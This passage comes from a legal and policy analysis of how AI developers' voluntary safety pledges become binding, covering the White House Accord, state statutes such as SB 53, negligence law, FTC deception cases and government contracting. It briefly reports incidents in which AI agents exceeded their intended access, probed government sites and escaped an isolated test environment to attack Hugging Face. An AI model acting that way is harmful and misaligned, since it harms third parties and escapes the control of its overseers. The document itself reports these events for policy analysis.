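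Others did not go as far. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but that does not commit xAI to admitting evaluators. Three days after the essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He noted that Meta had already delayed a model because of safety and security concerns. Google DeepMind, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers do not seem to have made a matching promise.

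It is not yet clear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has let in an embedded evaluator, or on what terms. An evaluator who can inspect unreleased models and publish without permission is a real check on a company, unlike one who sees only selected documents and reports to the chief executive.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is a useful baseline for judging the September pledge. Its outside reviewers may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. They may publish their disagreements, subject to limits on confidential information. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The September pledge would add much only if evaluators were present more regularly and saw the company's work before it reached a report.

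OpenAI has taken one costly step since Altman's promise, though for other reasons. By 25 September it had said it would pause training and some other uses of its most capable models, after incidents in which its agents exceeded their intended access, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A developer can therefore stop without waiting for its competitors, at least after something has gone wrong, but that is different from keeping a promise to stop before an accident.

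Amodei's second proposal, to coordinate the pace of progress, could face challenges under competition law, as the soy moratorium did. Each developer can admit evaluators on its own, so that part of the plan can spread without an agreement between rivals.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit explained in *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

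Fewer companies signed the Accord than the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed only the earlier text, and no European or Chinese developer signed the Accord. xAI, which had not signed in 2023, did sign, as did Meta, whose chief executive had recently played down the need for a general slowdown. His view did not necessarily conflict with signing, since a company can hire an auditor without slowing its training of models.

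The external auditor could address the main weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which was the lack of any way to monitor compliance. To do so, it would have to check what a company does, not only whether it has the right procedures. When Responsible Care introduced outside certification, the certifiers checked only procedures. Publishing the audit's results also matters, because a rival could not use a secret audit to decide whether to exercise restraint.

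Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord. On 4 October he appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). It is not clear whether Clayton will be able to inspect the companies, or what he could do if one broke its pledge.

### Companies that sign nothing

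A developer that ignores its rivals' pledges has not consented to them, because the pledges give it nothing to object to. When OpenAI promises to admit evaluators to its own offices, for example, it makes no claim against Mistral or DeepSeek.

Silence is more noticeable after a direct question, but it still does not amount to agreement. Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey and later told a reporter that it disagreed with the whole approach, so its silence was not acceptance of the institute's standards. The other three companies that did not respond may have disagreed too, had something to hide, or not wanted to spend time on a questionnaire.

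Silence could more readily count as consent among companies that had already agreed on how to make decisions. Suppose the members of the Frontier Model Forum adopted a rule that any proposed safety test would apply to all of them unless a member objected within 60 days. A member that received a proposal and said nothing could hardly claim later that it had never agreed. But it would be bound by its earlier acceptance of the rule rather than by its silence alone, and companies outside the forum would not be bound.

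A company that has made no pledge can still come under pressure. If most large developers gave evaluators access, then customers, investors and employees might begin to ask why one company refused. They could criticise it for falling below the usual standard even though it had never promised to meet it.

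## How law takes up developers' pledges

Legislation is the most direct way for domestic law to take up a pledge. A statute can require the pledged conduct of every large developer, including those that pledged nothing. Courts can also treat common safety practices as evidence of what a careful company does, consumer protection agencies can sue a company that misleads the public about its safety, and customers can write a pledge into a contract. None of these routes has to wait for custom to form slowly between states, because legislatures and courts already have authority over the companies in their territory.

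### Statutes

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS with analysis up to June 2026, compares nine texts on the most capable AI models: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a model law proposed by Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer should assess its models' risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework, sometimes with parts removed.

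California's SB 53 shows how a company's own promise can become a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If it doesn't comply, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

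Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. The two laws and the EU Code compare with SB 53 as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes, redactions allowed | Yes, redactions allowed | Yes, redactions allowed | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
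| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in California | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | As in California | Required | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

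The EU Code is voluntary, but it explains how to meet compulsory duties. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, but it gives few details. A developer that signs the Code can point to it as evidence that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it must still show that it meets the duties in some other way. The Code lets signatories skip an outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

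Most of the stricter ideas did not become law. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer state bills. New York's legislators removed a mandatory audit from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept its audit requirement. A Michigan bill also has one but was far from passing.

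This history supports the hopeful view that pledges lead to law. Companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and within about a year and a half California and New York had made publication compulsory. Legislators could see the practice was workable because companies were already following it. Anthropic also wrote its proposal for legislators and published it while they were debating the bills.

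In CSIS's more complicated explanation, the pledges and the laws developed together. Many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led work on part of the EU Code. The same people might have persuaded legislators to require frameworks even if no company had pledged to publish one.

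The pledges may also have limited what the law could require. According to CSIS, the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", since New York's and Massachusetts's bills soon moved towards it. Once a legislature has a text that large companies can accept, a stricter bill looks unusual and attracts opposition.

The best evidence for this view is what happened to the companies' Seoul promise to hold back models that were too risky. An early version of the RAISE Act would have banned deploying high-risk models in New York, but legislators removed the ban. CSIS thinks such provisions probably failed because of industry opposition and concern that they were too prescriptive. The duty to publish a document became law, but the promise to hold back a model, which is much more expensive to keep, stayed voluntary.

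Still, this doesn't show that California would have passed a stricter law without the pledges. Its legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, so he was not just asking for a weaker bill. Illinois has also shown that a state can go beyond the California model. That may become harder if Congress adopts the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that follows the states' approach and would block state laws on AI development for three years.

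SB 53 also lets developers weaken their frameworks, as long as the new version still covers the required topics. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as long as it explained the change. California can punish a company for breaking its framework, but only the version current at the time.

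### Negligence

A person harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence without relying on any AI statute. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do. Wildeford explains that a safety practice can become relevant once it is common in the industry and experts support it, even if some companies do not follow it.

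Suppose most large developers check whether a new model can write self-spreading malware. One developer skips the test, and its model creates a worm that disables a hospital's records. The hospital's lawyers could use the other developers' frameworks to argue that a careful company would have tested the model. This argument would work even if the developer had no framework of its own. If the developer had promised to run the test, the lawyers could also use the promise to show that it knew about the danger and thought the test was practical.

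American courts generally allow a company's own safety rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard. If they did, a company could make itself easier to sue by writing stricter rules than the law requires.

An industry cannot avoid liability by having no safety practices. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. The court found that the captains would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts, and it held the tugs' owner liable.

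The owner argued that tugs did not generally carry radios. Judge Learned Hand answered that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He went further than he needed to, because he also found no settled custom on radios, which some tugs carried and others did not.

Radios were also cheap and reliable by then, which makes the case more useful against an AI developer that skips an inexpensive test than against one that refuses to pause. A judge could easily say that every developer should run an inexpensive test that prevents serious harm, but would find it much harder to say that a careful company must stop training models for a year while its competitors continue, particularly if no developer has ever done so.

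No court appears to have decided, in a reported ruling, whether breaking a safety framework is evidence of negligence. Some suits could lead to rulings on what care an AI developer owes. Florida filed one on 1 June that includes a negligence claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, says the state wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers. But the suit is about the safety of ChatGPT's users, so it could end without any ruling on a framework for catastrophic risks.

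Negligence law also applies only after somebody has been hurt. The hospital would have to prove that the missing test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would have acted on the result. A very large disaster could cause more damage than the developer could pay for, and the prospect of a lawsuit would then deter the developer less than the size of the harm suggests.

### Deception

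If a company has misled the public, a government agency can sometimes act before anyone is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices. It considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

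The FTC used this power to make privacy policies enforceable. In the 1990s most American websites had no legal duty to publish a privacy policy, but many did. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of sharing its members' information after promising not to do so without permission. In 2002 it acted against Microsoft over claims about the security of a login service, although the agency knew of no break-in. Both companies settled.

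These settlements were usually orders that lasted up to 20 years. A company often paid little for first failing to honor a voluntary statement on its website, but the FTC could seek civil penalties if the company later broke the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

A safety pledge fits this precedent best when it describes what a company already does. If a developer says, "We test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before release," the statement becomes false when the developer releases an untested model. A pledge such as "We will pause training if our safeguards fall behind" is harder to enforce as a consumer promise, because a company that meant it at the time and later announced a change of mind may not have deceived anyone.

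The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may never have heard of the developer's framework. A bank or hospital that compared several developers before choosing one would be a better example of a misled customer. If a false promise is too hard to prove, the agency can argue that the company's conduct was unfair. It must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

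On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later the agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies. The agency reportedly also plans to question top executives.

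The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is comparing what the companies said with what they did. But the agency had not said whether it had found any violation when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) described the inquiry on 1 October. A subpoena does not mean that the agency will sue, and nothing public so far shows that it treats a broken safety framework as deception.

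California has gone further than the FTC. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

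The public assurances matter more to the deception claim than the internal policies, because a policy that outsiders never saw could not have misled them. A broken internal rule could still help California show that OpenAI knew its assurances were false. The state invokes its unfair competition law and public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community. Neither requires proof that Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's promises.

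Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. No court had tested California's allegations when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) described the case.

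Eight other states had each sued OpenAI on 14 October under their own consumer protection laws. The suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users, but the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested the chatbot adequately, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has better safeguards. If Arkansas won that restriction, a consumer protection case would produce something close to a court-ordered pause, which no American statute on frontier AI requires.

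### Contracts and government purchasing

A promise on a website is not usually a contract with everyone who reads it. English judges found an exception in 1893, in a case about a company that had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" as directed. The company said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. A customer, Louisa Carlill, used the ball, fell ill and won the money. The judges asked whether the promise was clear and whether the company had meant to be bound, questions that also apply to a state's declaration. But Carlill had also done what the company asked in its advertisement, and developers seldom ask readers of a safety framework to do anything.

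American customers have struggled to enforce privacy policies as contracts. Northwest Airlines told customers on its website that it would protect their information, then gave passengers' data to NASA. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim because the policy was a general statement and the passengers had not alleged that they read it. An agency like the FTC does not face that obstacle, since it only has to show that a statement was likely to mislead.

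A large customer can make a developer's pledge binding by writing it into their contract. Suppose a bank buys access to a developer's model, and the developer agrees to follow "its safety framework, as amended from time to time". The developer can then weaken the framework and still keep its promise to the bank. If the contract instead names the version published on a particular date, the bank can object when the developer departs from it. The bank would also want notice of safety incidents and the right to inspect test results and to leave without penalty.

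Only the parties can normally enforce such a contract. The bank might ignore a breach that endangers other people, especially if the model works well and replacing it would be expensive.

Governments are unusually powerful customers. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how the US government spread a set of voluntary cybersecurity standards through its own agencies. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standards in 2014. In 2016 officials reorganized federal agencies' annual security audits to match them. A 2017 presidential order required agencies to use the standards, and agencies that did so badly risked losing part of their technology budgets. Purchasing rules spread the standards to government contractors.

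The same standards are still voluntary for most private companies. Liu thinks they succeeded partly because the government first applied them to organisations it already controlled. She contrasts them with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which began as voluntary principles in 2012. A 2015 draft bill would have let the FTC enforce those principles against companies across the economy, but no member of Congress sponsored it. The government could not enforce the principles through contracts instead, because it was not a large customer of the companies it wanted to regulate.

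Liu argues that the government has more influence over AI developers, who want its business. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order inviting companies to submit their most capable models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order forbids compulsory licensing, but an agency could still refuse to buy a model that had skipped the review, or require a supplier to follow its own published framework. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release, but these agreements do not by themselves turn the companies' other pledges into contract terms.

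If a contractor lies about meeting such terms to get paid, the government can cancel the contract and, under the False Claims Act, seek three times its losses. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with federal cybersecurity rules. A similar claim against an AI developer would require a specific contractual duty and evidence that the developer knew it had not met that duty.

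The weakness of this route is that the government can also use its influence to remove safeguards. An agency that wants a model quickly might waive a test, and a new president can cancel an order as easily as Trump issued one.

### Whether companies will promise less

All four routes can discourage a company from making clear promises, because a company that expects courts to enforce its words has a reason to keep them vague or to reserve the right to change them. If a developer says it will run five tests and runs only four, a prosecutor can point to the missing one, but if it promised only "appropriate testing", there may be nothing definite to point to.

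There is little direct evidence that this is happening to AI safety pledges. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and OpenAI had loosened its own framework before California passed the law. Companies also weaken promises that no law makes enforceable. In early 2025, Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and Wildeford notes that it cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

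The financial threat is also small so far. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover. Repeated violations could cost more, and a company may fear bad publicity or a court order more than a fine. But a developer that expects to gain billions from a model is unlikely to rewrite its whole framework to avoid a single penalty.

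Enforcement can also make a strong promise more valuable. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a safety pledge that the developer can ignore. If breaking the pledge would be expensive, a developer that intends to keep it can distinguish itself from one that does not, much as the smoke-ball company tried to do with its bank deposit. This helps only if customers care about the risk, and they may care much less about a danger that falls mostly on strangers than about the security of their own data.

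Legislators can reduce developers' incentive to write vague frameworks by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities and protects its model weights, but the developer decides how demanding its own standards are. A stricter law could require every framework to name the tests, the result that triggers extra safeguards, and the person who decides whether to release the model. A company could then no longer lower its legal risk by leaving those details out, though it could still set a lenient threshold unless a regulator or an outside body set it.

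A safe harbour offers some legal protection to a company that meets a recognised standard. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah, for example, give organisations a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes follow standards such as NIST's, according to Liu. An equivalent for AI would give developers a reason to make specific promises, because keeping them would help in court. But the protection should depend on an outside standard and on evidence that the company met it. If a developer could qualify by following a framework it wrote itself, its safest legal option would be to write a weak one.

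Developers also need to be able to correct a mistaken promise without being free to escape it whenever it becomes inconvenient. The FTC faced a similar problem in 2004, when Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes, loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected. The agency objected to the retroactive change but did not require the company to keep its old policy forever. An AI statute could follow the same approach by requiring a developer to give several months' notice before weakening its framework, and to keep the old version in force for any model it had already begun to train.
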